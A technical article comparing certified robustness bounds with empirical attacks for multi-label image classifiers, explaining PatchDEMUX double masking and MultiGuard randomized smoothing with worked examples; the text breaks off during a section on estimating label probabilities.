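# Certified robustness bounds and empirical attacks in the evaluation of multi-label classifiers

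## Multi-label classifiers, attacks and certified bounds

A multi-label classifier outputs a set of labels for one input. Given a photograph of a street, it might return "person", "bicycle" and "dog", whereas a single-label classifier would have to pick one. Applications include traffic recognition, video surveillance, retail checkout, disease detection and document sorting. Like other neural networks, multi-label classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered to change the output. The attacker may try to remove true labels, add false ones, or do both.

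Researchers study this weakness in two ways. They can attack the classifier and measure how far its performance falls, or they can prove a lower bound, called a certificate, on its performance under any attack of a stated kind. Performance under the strongest attack of that kind is unknown, but it lies between the certified bound and the performance measured under attack. The main dispute is whether someone who has a certificate still needs to run attacks.

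### The task and its metrics

*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025), a defense for multi-label image classifiers, represents the correct answer for an image as a string of c bits, one for each possible label, with a 1 wherever the label applies. There are 2^c such strings, so a classifier with 80 labels has more than 10^24 possible answers.

In practice the network gives each label a score, and a rule turns the scores into a set. The threshold rule outputs every label whose score exceeds a cut-off, while the top-k rule outputs the k labels with the highest scores. Under the threshold rule, an attacker can add many false labels without removing any true ones. Under top-k the size of the output is fixed, so a false label can enter only by replacing another label.

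Three counts describe the result on an image. True positives (TP) are labels that apply and that the classifier outputs; false positives (FP) are labels that it outputs although they do not apply; false negatives (FN) are labels that apply and that it misses. The usual metrics follow from these:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If the street photograph has three true labels and the classifier outputs all three along with ten false ones, recall is 1, precision is 3/13 and F1 is 3/8. A guarantee about recall alone would not rule out those false labels.

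The top-k rule is simpler because precision, recall and F1 all depend on the same count. If an image has n true labels and t of them are among the k outputs, precision is t/k, recall is t/n and F1 is 2t/(k + n). Jia, Qu and Gong (2022) therefore prove a lower bound on t, which they call the certified intersection size, for *MultiGuard*, a defense based on voting over noisy copies of the input. Because k is fixed, even a perfect classifier has a precision of only 1/3 when k = 3 and the image has one true label.

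Micro-averaging adds up the counts over all images in the test set and computes the ratio once, which gives more weight to images with many labels. Average precision is the average of the precision measured at each level of recall as the cut-off is lowered. It covers all cut-offs, so it is not interchangeable with precision at the one cut-off that a deployed system uses.

### Two threat models

A threat model specifies which changes an attacker may make to an input. Most work on multi-label certificates uses one of two threat models.

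In the first threat model, the attacker adds to the image a perturbation δ whose l2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is at most R. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If these run from 0 to 1 and R is 0.5, the attacker can change one number by half its range, or all of them by about 0.0013 each, a third of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. The perturbation can therefore be faint noise spread over the picture or a stronger change in very few places.

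In the second threat model, the attacker chooses a region of limited size, called a patch, and can put anything inside it. Jacob and colleagues write the attacked image as r∘x + (1 − r)∘x′, where x is the original, x′ is any other image, ∘ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the mask r is 0 inside the patch and 1 outside. A square patch covering 2% of the same image is about 32 pixels wide. People take this threat model seriously because an attacker can print a patch and put it in front of a camera, with no access to the image file.

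A certificate against l2-bounded perturbations does not guarantee robustness to patches, or vice versa, because each threat model allows changes that the other excludes. A patch that changes 1,000 pixels by half their range in all three colour channels has an l2 norm of about 27, more than fifty times the limit of 0.5. Faint noise over the whole image can stay within the l2 limit but does not fit inside a patch.

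### The order of the four scores

An attack produces one altered input, and anyone can check the resulting score by running the classifier on it. Most attacks on images use projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that most increases the classifier's error and, after each step, moves it back within the limits of the threat model. A certificate proves that a property holds for every input the threat model allows, including those nobody has thought of.

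Write S for the set of inputs that the threat model allows, starting from an image x, and m(x′) for the metric on an input x′. The worst-case score is the minimum of m over S. A certified score is a number that m(x′) never falls below for any x′ in S, so it cannot exceed the minimum. An attacked score is the value of m at one particular member of S, so it cannot lie below the minimum. The original image also belongs to S, because the attacker is free to change nothing. This gives

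certified score ≤ worst-case score ≤ attacked score ≤ clean score

for any one model, set of inputs, metric and threat model. The first inequality needs a sound certificate, meaning one that never claims more robustness than the system has. The last needs a rule of bookkeeping, because attacks sometimes backfire. Suppose that a patch meant to hide the bicycle leaves it in the output but happens to suppress a false "truck". Precision goes up. The evaluator must then discard the attack and count the clean result, and only with that rule is the attacked score sure to be no higher than the clean one.

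An attack can lower precision on one image while raising micro-averaged precision, which is pooled over the test set. For example, on an image with two correct predicted labels and no false ones, an attack might add one false label and, by accident, one true label that the classifier had missed. Precision on that image falls from 1 to 3/4, but pooled precision rises if it was below 1/2. The evaluator should therefore apply the rule to the metric in the final table. Recall does not have this problem, since the number of true labels is fixed.

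The gap is the distance between the attacked score and the certified score, and the worst-case score lies between the two. A wide gap can come from a weak attack, a loose certificate or both, and one cannot tell which from the width alone.

Because an attack searches only a tiny part of S, its failure does not prove that the model is safe. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) explains that a successful attack gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that works, while a failed one does not show that the model is safe at the size tried. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark in which every problem has a successful attack, some of them deliberately planted where projected gradient descent has trouble finding them.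 The winning program found one in all 50 problems. Jia and colleagues recall a less artificial example, a multi-label defense that relied on knowledge of how the labels relate. Its own inventors broke it with an adaptive attack, which is one designed with full knowledge of the defense.

A failed certificate is just as inconclusive, because most certificates replace the network with something simpler that covers all its possible outputs and some impossible ones too. Suppose a toy network has one input x between 0 and 1, two hidden units h1 and h2 that both equal x, and a final score of 0.5 + h1 − h2. The score is always 0.5. Interval bound propagation, one of the methods that Tang analyses, passes on only the range of each unit, so it ignores that h1 and h2 are always equal. It allows for h1 = 0 and h2 = 1, and therefore bounds the score between −0.5 and 1.5. If the label needs a score above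 0, the certificate fails, even though no attack can succeed.

In the street photograph, suppose that the clean output is exactly "person", "bicycle" and "dog", all correct, and that the threat model is a single patch. A certificate proves that "person" survives every patch, and an attack finds a patch that removes "bicycle". For "dog", the certificate fails, and so does every attack tried. Clean recall is then 1, attacked recall is 2/3 and certified recall is 1/3. The worst-case recall is 1/3 if some single patch removes both "bicycle" and "dog", and 2/3 otherwise. A tighter certificate that also covered "dog" would prove that worst-case recall is 2/3. A new patch that removed only "dog" would show that this label is vulnerable too, but attacked recall would stay at 2/3 and the worst case would remain unknown.

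### Why exact answers are scarce

Computing the worst case exactly settles whether a label can be attacked. For a label under the threshold rule, this means finding the minimum of its score over S. If the minimum is above the cut-off, the label is predicted for every input in S. If it is below, the input that reaches it is a successful attack.

The activation functions make the problem difficult. Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Once the pattern of which units are on and off is fixed, the network is a linear function, and minimizing it over a box of allowed inputs is easy. But n units have up to 2^n such patterns. Tang cites a proof that the general problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that checking a proposed attack is quick, but no known method quickly finds an attack or rules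 one out for every network. Another benchmark in the 2025 competition illustrates why. Its proposer, Edoardo Manino, encoded logical formulas as ReLU networks with one hidden layer, so that a violating input exists exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore also be a fast solver for such formulas, and computer scientists have looked for one for decades without success.

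However, NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases and doesn't determine how well a good program does on a given network. The best current evidence on that comes from VNN-COMP, which has run every year since 2020. The strongest programs compute quick bounds on a graphics processor. If the bounds are inconclusive, they split the problem into cases and repeat. The table gives the results that Kaulen and colleagues report for the 2025 winner, α,β-CROWN. A problem counts as decided if the program proved the property or found a counterexample.

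| Image classifier | Parameters | Problems decided |
|---|---|---|
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 of 200 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The organizers allowed about 100 seconds for each problem in the first three rows. The share of decided cases would presumably be higher on an unselected test set, because the proposers of those benchmarks, who also built the winning program, had removed the images that a basic method could already verify. Another program, NNV, returned more answers on CIFAR-100, but 19 of them drew penalties when the organizers rescored the counterexamples with a small numerical tolerance. The last row shows that a large parameter count alone does not rule out exact methods, but it covers only 18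 problems, which range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all of them. The number of units whose state is uncertain probably matters more than the size of the network, and small perturbations leave fewer such units.

The 2026 edition kept to much the same scale. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list VGG-16, again with 18 problems, as the largest image classifier, and the vision transformers still have fewer than 80,000 parameters. All the classifiers in the table are single-label. The competition's closest task to multi-label classification uses a cut-down object detector for images of 52 by 52 pixels, for which the verifier must prove that at least one box still detects the object. A multi-label evaluation would test each label of each image separately, and then test which labels the same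 perturbation can change at once.

Exact verification can answer some specific questions about large image models, especially when the perturbation is small, but it cannot yet reliably compute the worst-case score of a large multi-label classifier over a test set. Evaluators therefore have only an interval for that score, and they disagree about how much of the interval they need to know.

Jacob and colleagues take the position that a certificate is enough, because the certified lower bound holds whatever the attacker does, so running existing multi-label attacks "is not necessary". The opposing view is that attacks are still needed, because without them nobody can tell a fragile classifier from a robust one with a loose certificate. A more sceptical position is that neither certificates nor attacks settle whether a classifier is secure in use, since both cover only the changes that the threat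 model allows, and a real attacker can make others.

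## The case that a certificate makes attacks unnecessary

Jacob and colleagues define certified precision and certified recall for PatchDEMUX and conclude that "an empirical evaluation of existing multi-label attack vectors is not necessary". They argue that every patch attack, published or future, produces a patch that the certificate already covers, so none can push precision or recall below the certified values.

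The same argument appears in *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), the work on single-label classifiers from which PatchDEMUX takes its main component. One remark in its evaluation is titled "no need to implement adaptive attacks". Xiang and colleagues released code that measures clean and certified accuracy but includes no attack, and they later added a note about this to the project's page.

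A certified score also has a practical advantage, because it stays the same when someone finds a better attack. A score measured by attacks would then fall, so an evaluation by attack is never finished.

### Defenses that failed under adaptive attacks

The best support for the position is the history of defenses that had no certificate. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that, to be strong, such a defense must withstand both existing and future attacks within its threat model. Anyone who proposes a defense should therefore attempt an adaptive attack built after the defense is complete, and build a new one if the defense changes.

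By this definition, an attack that is older than the defense cannot be adaptive. This supports Jacob and colleagues' statement about existing attacks. If they had run published multi-label attacks against PatchDEMUX and all had failed, the result would have been weak evidence of robustness, because nobody had designed those attacks to defeat PatchDEMUX.

Even evaluations with adaptive attacks have a poor record. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined defenses published at three leading machine-learning conferences. They got past thirteen defenses whose inventors had tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since each needs careful tuning to its target. Thirteen cases don't give a failure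 rate for defenses in general, but they show that competent researchers can fail to break their own defense and wrongly conclude that it is robust.

The multi-label example is the defense in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers* (Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2020), which uses logical rules about how labels relate, such as "every cat is an animal" and "no vehicle is an animal". An attacker who gets a photograph of a motorbike labeled "cat" will often fail to get it labeled "animal" too, and the output then breaks a rule. The defense rejects inputs whose outputs break the rules too badly.

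To measure how badly, Melacci and colleagues turn each rule into a formula. If the scores run from 0 to 1, the penalty for the rule about cats is

penalty = cat × (1 − animal)

If "cat" scores 0.9 and "animal" scores 0.1, the penalty is 0.81. If both score 0.9, the penalty is 0.09. The defense adds up the weighted penalties for all the rules and rejects the input if the total exceeds a threshold. Training also uses these penalties to push the classifier towards consistent outputs on unlabelled images.

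The defense detected adversarial examples well when the attacker did not know the rules. Melacci and colleagues then wrote an adaptive attack that includes the penalty in its objective, so it searches for an input with both wrong labels and a low penalty. This attack bypassed the defense, although it needed a larger perturbation. They leave open how hard it would be for a real attacker to work out the rules, but a rule such as "cats are animals" is easy to guess. *Semantic Aware Multi Label Adversarial Attacks* (2024) makes consistency a goal in its own right. It describes a search over a graph of label relations for the further labels that an attack must change to keep the output coherent, which would leave a rule-based check with less to detect.

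So the defense made attacks harder, but how much harder depends on the attacker's skill and knowledge. A certificate holds regardless of both, even against an attacker who has read the code and knows every weight in the network.

### How double masking defeats a patch

PatchDEMUX treats a classifier with 80 labels as 80 yes-or-no classifiers, one for each label. Any certified defense for single-label classifiers can then protect each of the 80. Some of these defenses work only with special network designs and would need a separate network for each label. Jacob and colleagues chose PatchCleanser for their experiments partly because it works with any network.

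PatchCleanser removes a patch by covering it with a blank square, or mask. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so prepares enough masks that a patch in any position fits completely inside at least one. On an image 224 pixels wide, a patch 32 pixels wide (2% of the image's area) can start at any of 193 horizontal positions. With six masks in a row, each must cover patches starting at up to 33 of these positions, so it must be 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide. The same calculation applies vertically, giving 36 overlapping masks, each covering about 8% of the image, four times the area of the patch. Using fewer masks would save computing time, but they would have to be larger.

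Suppose a patch in the street photograph makes the classifier miss the dog. The defense runs the classifier on 36 copies of the photograph, each with a different mask. If all 36 predictions for "dog" agreed, the defense would output that prediction and stop. Here they disagree, because the classifier detects the dog only in the copy whose mask covers the patch.

A majority vote would give the wrong result, so the defense tests the minority answer in a second round. It keeps the mask that produced that answer and runs the classifier again with each of the 36 masks added in turn. If the original mask covers the patch, the rest of the image is clean, and the classifier should still detect the dog wherever the second mask is placed. All 36 answers agree, so the defense outputs "dog".

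The attacker might instead arrange the patch so that the classifier gives the wrong answer on a minority of the masked copies. None of the masks on those copies covers the patch, but in the second round one of the additional masks does, and the classifier's answer should then change. Because the 36 answers differ, the defense discards the minority answer. If no minority answer passes the test, the defense outputs the majority answer.

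The certification procedure can guarantee that a patch won't change the defense's answer. It takes a clean image with known true labels and checks, one label at a time, whether the classifier gives the right answer under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. With 36 masks, there are 666 such pairs. Xiang and colleagues prove that if the classifier is right on all 666 masked images, no patch can change the defense's answer for that label.

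The proof depends on one observation. Once a mask covers the patch, the attacked image is identical to the clean image under the same mask, because the two differed only inside the patch. The classifier therefore gives the right answer on every masked copy in which at least one mask covers the patch. The defense can return an answer in three ways, and none of them can produce a wrong one:

- All the answers in the first round agree. One of the masks covers the patch and gives the right answer, so the agreed answer is right.
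- A minority answer passes the second round. One of the additional masks covers the patch and gives the right answer, and since all the answers agree, they are all right.
- No minority answer passes, and the defense returns the majority answer. If that were wrong, the mask that covers the patch would have given a minority answer. All its second-round answers would have been right, so it would have passed, and the defense would have returned it instead.

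The proof holds whatever the patch looks like. A colour patch of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are more than 10^7,000 possible patches. An attack could try only a tiny fraction of them, but the evaluator covers them all with 666 runs of the classifier, without generating any patches. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of the test images against a patch covering 2% of the image, with an accuracy of 83.9% on images without a patch.

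The check is stricter than necessary. Two masks together can hide up to 16% of the image, whereas the patch covers only 2%. If some pair of masks hides the dog, "dog" fails certification, even though a patch of the permitted size might be far too small to hide the dog or mislead the classifier.

### From single labels to precision and recall

Jacob and colleagues run the certification procedure for every label, whether it applies to the image or not, and count the results. A label that applies and passes is a certified true positive. A label that applies and fails is a possible false negative, and one that does not apply and fails is a possible false positive. The bounds are then

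certified precision = certified TP / (certified TP + possible FP)

certified recall = certified TP / (certified TP + possible FN)

Suppose that in the street photograph, "person" passes while "bicycle" and "dog" fail. Two labels that don't apply, "truck" and "cat", also fail because the classifier reports them when certain masks are in place. That gives one certified true positive, two possible false negatives and two possible false positives, so certified precision and certified recall are both 1/3.

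Precision rises with the number of true positives and falls with the number of false positives. The formula uses the fewest true positives and the most false positives that an attack could leave, so its result cannot exceed the actual precision and is a valid floor. The denominator of recall is fixed, so the fewest true positives give a valid floor for recall. Adding up the counts over all images gives floors for the whole test set.

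Certification happens only during evaluation. In use, the defense runs just the masking rounds, which are already slow. Jacob and colleagues measured a median of 31 milliseconds per image for the undefended network and 5.7 seconds for the defended one. Each run on a masked image produces predictions for all 80 labels, and running the network separately for each label would take far longer.

### Results on photographs

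Jacob and colleagues ran their main experiments on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes with 80 labels, and tested on about 41,000 of its images. Their classifier is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of small tiles. They trained it further on masked images so that it would tolerate masks better. They assumed a patch covering 2% of the image and used 36 masks.

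Varying the threshold gives a curve of precision against recall. Average precision here is the area under that curve from 25% recall up, scaled so that a perfect classifier gets 100. In the certified rows of the table, both precision and recall are certified values.

| MS-COCO, vision transformer | Precision at 25% recall | Precision at 50% recall | Precision at 75% recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
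| Undefended, no attack | 99.9 | 99.7 | 96.1 | 91.1 |
| Defended, no attack | 99.9 | 99.2 | 87.8 | 85.3 |
| Certified, each label separately | 95.4 | 51.0 | 22.7 | 41.8 |
| Certified, tighter procedure | 95.7 | 56.0 | 26.4 | 44.9 |

The tighter procedure takes into account that a single patch cannot be in two places at once.

Without an attack, the defense lowers average precision by about six points. The strength of its guarantee depends on the threshold. At 25% certified recall, at least 95.7% of the labels in the output are correct under any 2% patch, which is a strong guarantee for someone who can accept many missing labels. At 75% certified recall the guarantee is weak, because the separate procedure allows more than three possible false labels for every certified true one. Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop to masks that hide objects, a problem that the many small objects in MS-COCO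 make worse. A ResNet, an older type of network, had a certified average precision of 37.5 with the tighter procedure.

Results were better on PASCAL VOC, a dataset with 20 labels and about 5,000 test images, than on MS-COCO. Average precision was 96.1 for the undefended classifier and 92.6 for the defended one. The certified values were 54.9 and 56.0. Jacob and colleagues report an advantage of about 12 points over MS-COCO on the certified measures and attribute it to the smaller number of labels. However, the PASCAL VOC classifier had no extra training with masks. Without that training, the MS-COCO classifier had a certified average precision of 38.0, so the like-for-like difference is 18 points.

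They used the same version to study patch size. The certified values below come from the tighter procedure, and the last column is the difference between the two scores.

| Patch size, share of image | Defended, no attack | Certified | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 85.7 | 51.2 | 34.6 |
| 2% | 83.8 | 38.0 | 45.8 |
| 8% | 80.1 | 19.7 | 60.4 |
| 32% | 70.0 | 6.2 | 63.8 |

Larger patches lower the certified score because the attacker controls more of the image and because the defender needs larger masks, which make certification fail more often. Only the attacker's extra control is a real loss of security, and readers can't tell from the certified score how much of the drop comes from each of the two causes.

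*WIP* (for "work in progress"), a February 2024 workshop paper by Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, describes an earlier version of the method and gives figures for a single threshold, which is closer to how a deployed classifier works. With a threshold of 0.8, the defended ResNet reached a certified precision of 47.36% and a certified recall of 38.55% on MS-COCO against a 2% patch. Without an attack, its precision was 92.67% and its recall was 61.75%.

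The undefended classifier had a recall of 79.23%, so at this threshold the defense missed an additional 17 of every 100 true labels with no attacker present. The tentative explanation in the workshop paper is again that the masks hide small objects. An operator should count these missed labels as a drawback of the guarantee, because they occur in normal use, while the guarantee helps only under attack.

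### What the certified floor settles

The logic of the claim is sound, but its wording is slightly too strong. Jacob and colleagues write that real-world performance "will always be higher" than the certified values, and Xiang and colleagues say much the same about accuracy, but the proofs establish only that performance is at least as high. If every label of an image passes certification, for example, certified precision and recall are both 1, and the actual values cannot be higher.

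Averaged over MS-COCO, performance under attack may well be higher than the certified floor. The tighter bound is calculated as if the attacker could put the patch in one place to remove true labels and in another to add false ones, a combination that Jacob and colleagues acknowledge may be impossible. But they have not proved that performance stays strictly above the floor, and only an attack that reached the floor could show that it doesn't.

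"Real-world" also needs a qualification, because the certification procedure requires the true labels, which nobody has for a new photograph. Xiang and colleagues say explicitly that they don't guarantee correctness for individual images in deployment. The certified score is a proved lower bound on performance for the test images, but only an estimate of that bound for the photographs a deployed camera takes, and a good estimate only if those photographs resemble the test set.

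The defender must also have estimated the patch's size and shape correctly. If the real patch is larger than assumed, it may not fit inside any mask, and the proof no longer applies. On 500 ImageNet images, Xiang and colleagues certified 68.2% against a square patch covering 1% of the image, but only 49.8% against any rectangle of the same area. They could certify both because they stated the threat model in advance and built the masks for it.

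Even within the threat model, the certificate doesn't determine the worst-case average precision, which could be anywhere between the guaranteed 44.9 and the 85.3 that the defended classifier achieves without an attack. If it is 80, PatchDEMUX is an excellent defense with a loose certificate, but if it is 46, a good attacker can nearly halve its performance. The paper contains no attack that would narrow this range. It does report 49.5 for an "FP attacker", who tries only to add false labels, and 46.0 for an "FN attacker", who tries only to remove true ones, but these figures are also certified bounds, obtained without optimizing a patch.

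The undefended classifier has no attacked score either, so the results don't show how much protection the defense adds. The defense lowers average precision without an attack from 91.1 to 85.3, and only the defended classifier has a certified lower bound. A classifier without a certificate could still be fairly robust. Jacob and colleagues have good reason to think the undefended one is not, since printed patches have fooled many vision systems, but they could have measured the difference by attacking it.

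The extra training with masks increased certified average precision from 38.0 to 44.9, while the clean score of the defended classifier rose by only 1.5 points. The classifier may have become harder to attack, or it may have become better at recognizing objects behind masks, which makes it easier to certify. Both would be useful, but only the first would give users more protection.

Whether the open interval matters depends on the decision being made. If an operator needs an average precision of at least 40 under attack, the certificate is sufficient, and attacks under the same threat model would not change the decision. If the requirement is 60, the certificate cannot show that the system meets it. An attack that brought the score down to 55 would show that the system fails, but the failure of every attack tried would not establish that it passes.

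The width of the interval also varies greatly between labels. For "person", the workshop paper gives an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.952 without an attack and a certified value of 0.858, so an attack would add little information. For "toaster", the values are 0.158 and 0.013. The certificate guarantees almost nothing for that label, but the defended classifier detects toasters so poorly that an attacker has little to gain.

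Supporters of the position can reply that the upper end of the interval has no value for security. An attacked score of 75 would tempt readers to believe that the system will score at least 75 under any attack, and the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke show that such beliefs can be wrong. This is a strong argument against relying on attacks that failed, but it has much less force against attacks that succeed. A patch that removes "dog" from the output proves that the label is vulnerable, and no later discovery can undo that. It also took successful attacks to show that the thirteen defenses did not work.

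## How randomized smoothing certifies a set of labels

PatchDEMUX can cover a patch with a mask because the patch occupies a single region, but a perturbation with a small l2 norm can spread over the whole image, so no mask would remove it. Randomized smoothing is a common way to certify large networks against such perturbations. It adds random noise much stronger than the perturbation, which limits the perturbation's effect. MultiGuard uses this method, and its theorem extends a guarantee that earlier researchers proved for single-label classifiers.

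### A vote over noisy copies

The defender can start from any classifier, called the base classifier. The defender adds Gaussian noise to each of many copies of the input, changing every number in the image by an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The base classifier labels each copy, and the smoothed classifier outputs the label with the most votes.

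An attacker who adds a perturbation δ to the image shifts every noisy copy by δ. This could completely change the base classifier's answer on the original image, but it changes the vote much less. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains that the vote depends on a whole distribution of points around the image, which a small shift cannot change much. If σ is 0.5, the noise on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has an l2 norm of about 194, nearly 400 times that of a perturbation with norm 0.5.

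Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how large a shift the vote can withstand. Suppose that the base classifier outputs "dog" on a noisy copy with probability at least p_A, and any other label with probability at most p_B. The smoothed classifier then outputs "dog" under every perturbation whose l2 norm is below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

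Φ(z) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of z, and Φ⁻¹ turns a share back into z. If p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, R is 1.28σ, or 0.64 when σ is 0.5.

The proof looks for the base classifier on which the attack would work best. All the evaluator knows is that the classifier outputs "dog" on 90% of the noisy copies. In the worst case, the other 10% all lie at the far end of the cloud in the direction of δ, behind a flat boundary at right angles to it, so that the shift carries as many copies as possible across the boundary. Measured along δ, the cloud is an ordinary bell curve. An attack of size R can therefore lower the probability of a label from p to no less than

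down(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ)

and, by the same argument, raise it from q to no more than

up(q) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + R/σ)

A shift of length σ can lower the probability of "dog" under noise from 0.9 to 0.61. A shift of 1.28σ can lower it to 0.5, at which point "dog" may no longer have a majority of the votes.

This argument does not depend on how the base classifier works, so it applies to networks of any size. The bound is also tight, meaning that nobody can certify a radius larger than R from p_A and p_B alone. For every perturbation longer than R, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier that has the same probabilities and on which the attack succeeds.

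A real network is unlikely to resemble that worst case, so its smoothed version may withstand larger perturbations than the certificate covers. Only attacks or more information about the network could show whether it does. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses more information, deriving larger radii by assuming that the base classifier is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output changes at a limited rate as the input changes. Using these radii requires showing that the network in question has this property.

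More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote but also hides details the classifier needs. The table shows this trade-off on ImageNet, where Cohen and colleagues picked the best noise level for each radius.

| l2 radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

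The base classifier was trained on noisy images, since a network trained only on clean ones cannot be expected to label noisy ones correctly.

### From one label to several

*Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2019) was a first step towards certifying sets of labels. The base classifier still outputs one label for each noisy copy, but the smoothed classifier outputs the k labels with the most votes. To remove "dog" from the output, an attacker must give k other labels more votes than "dog" has. The certificate takes into account that those k labels must share the remaining votes. On ImageNet, with perturbations of norm below 0.5, the correct label provably stays in first place for 46.6% of images, among the first three for 57.8% and among the first five for 62.8%.

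An evaluator can apply this method to a photograph with several true labels by computing a radius for each one and counting the labels whose radius exceeds R. But the method certifies one label at a time and treats the other true labels as competing labels. If "bicycle" overtakes "person" and both are correct, the method counts this as a failure, although the output is no worse.

In MultiGuard, the base classifier outputs k′ labels for each noisy copy. The label probability of "person" is the probability that "person" is among those k′ labels, so the label probabilities add up to k′. The smoothed classifier outputs the k labels with the highest label probabilities, and k need not equal k′. Jia and colleagues used k′ = 1 and k = 3 on PASCAL VOC, and k′ = 3 and k = 10 on two datasets with about 80 labels each.

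The certificate is a whole number e, called the certified intersection size. At least e of the true labels remain among the k predicted labels under every perturbation of norm at most R, although the proof does not identify which ones. Because k is fixed, at most k − e of the predicted labels can be false.

### How the theorem works

The proof is by contradiction. If an image has d true labels and an attack leaves fewer than e of them in the output, at least d − e + 1 true labels are missing and the output contains at least k − e + 1 false labels. Each of these false labels must have a label probability at least as high as every missing true label's. If the evaluator can show that no permitted attack causes this, at least e true labels remain in the output.

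This requires a floor under the label probabilities of the true labels after an attack and a ceiling on those of the false ones. Let p_1, p_2 and so on be lower bounds on the label probabilities of the true labels without an attack, from highest to lowest. Let q_1, q_2 and so on be upper bounds for the false labels, also from highest to lowest, and let s = k − e + 1. The theorem certifies e labels if

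max{ down(p_e), (k′/u) × down(P_u/k′) } > min{ up(q_s), (k′/v) × up(Q_v/k′) }

P_u is the sum of u lower bounds, beginning with p_e. Q_v is the sum of v upper bounds, ending with q_s. The evaluator chooses u from 1 to d − e + 1 and v from 1 to s to make the inequality as easy as possible to satisfy. The certified intersection size is the largest e that satisfies the inequality, or 0 if none does.

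The first term on each side considers one label alone and follows directly from the single-label argument. The second term considers several labels jointly and depends on an extension of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics. In this setting, the original lemma gives the worst possible arrangement for one yes-or-no question, such as whether the base classifier outputs "person". If the evaluator applies it separately to "person" and "bicycle", it puts both labels at the end of the cloud that the attack moves the copies away from. But the base classifier outputs only k′ labels on each copy. If k′ = 1, "person" and "bicycle" cannot both occupy that end, so their two worst cases cannot happen together.

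Jia and colleagues therefore apply the lemma to the number of true labels that the base classifier outputs on a copy, divided by k′. This fraction always lies between 0 and 1, which is enough for the proof. The result is a lower bound on the total label probability of u true labels after an attack. The largest of u numbers is at least their average, so at least one of these labels has a label probability of at least 1/u of that total. The same reasoning limits how much false labels can gain, since v of them cannot all gain as much as one could alone.

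### A worked example

In this example, a photograph has two true labels, "person" and "bicycle". The base classifier and the smoothed classifier each output a single label (k′ = k = 1), and R = σ. The lower bounds on the label probabilities are 0.40 for "person" and 0.35 for "bicycle", and every other label has an upper bound of 0.02. Can an attack put a false label first?

With the individual terms, the comparison is

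down(0.40) = Φ(−0.25 − 1) = 0.105

up(0.02) = Φ(−2.05 + 1) = 0.146

The floor under "person" is below the ceiling on the false labels, so the certificate fails. The joint term starts from the total of 0.75 instead:

½ × down(0.75) = ½ × Φ(0.67 − 1) = ½ × 0.372 = 0.186

One of the two true labels therefore keeps a label probability of at least 0.186, which no false label can reach. The certified intersection size is 1, and the top label is provably a true one. An attack might still replace "person" with "bicycle", but this would leave precision and recall unchanged.

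The separate floors for the two labels are 0.105 and 0.083, which sum to 0.188, about half the joint floor of 0.372. Because the joint floor is higher, the joint term extends the certified radius in this example to 1.09σ, compared with 0.90σ for the individual terms. The single-label method treats "bicycle" as a rival of "person", so it certifies "person" only up to 0.07σ, even if the label probability of "bicycle" is known to be exactly 0.35.

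Now let the smoothed classifier output three labels, as in the experiments on PASCAL VOC, and leave everything else unchanged. To remove both true labels, an attacker needs three false labels to overtake them, and the joint term limits the weakest of the three to

⅓ × up(0.06) = 0.097

Even the individual floor of 0.105 is now enough for MultiGuard to guarantee one of the two true labels, which gives a certified recall of 1/2 and a certified precision of 1/3. MultiGuard cannot certify both, because the floor for "bicycle" is 0.083 and the ceiling for two false labels is 0.113. The single-label method still certifies nothing. If "bicycle" takes one of the three places, two false labels could displace "person", since their ceiling of 0.113 is also above 0.105.

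### Estimating the label probabilities

The evaluator has to estimate a deep network's label probabilities because nobody can compute them exactly. Jia and colleagues run the base classifier on n = 1,000 noisy copies of each image and count how often each label appears. The Clopper-Pearson method, a standard way to put a confidence interval around a proportion, turns each count into a bound on that label's probability. For a true label, the lower bound is roughly the smallest probability that could plausibly have produced the observed count.

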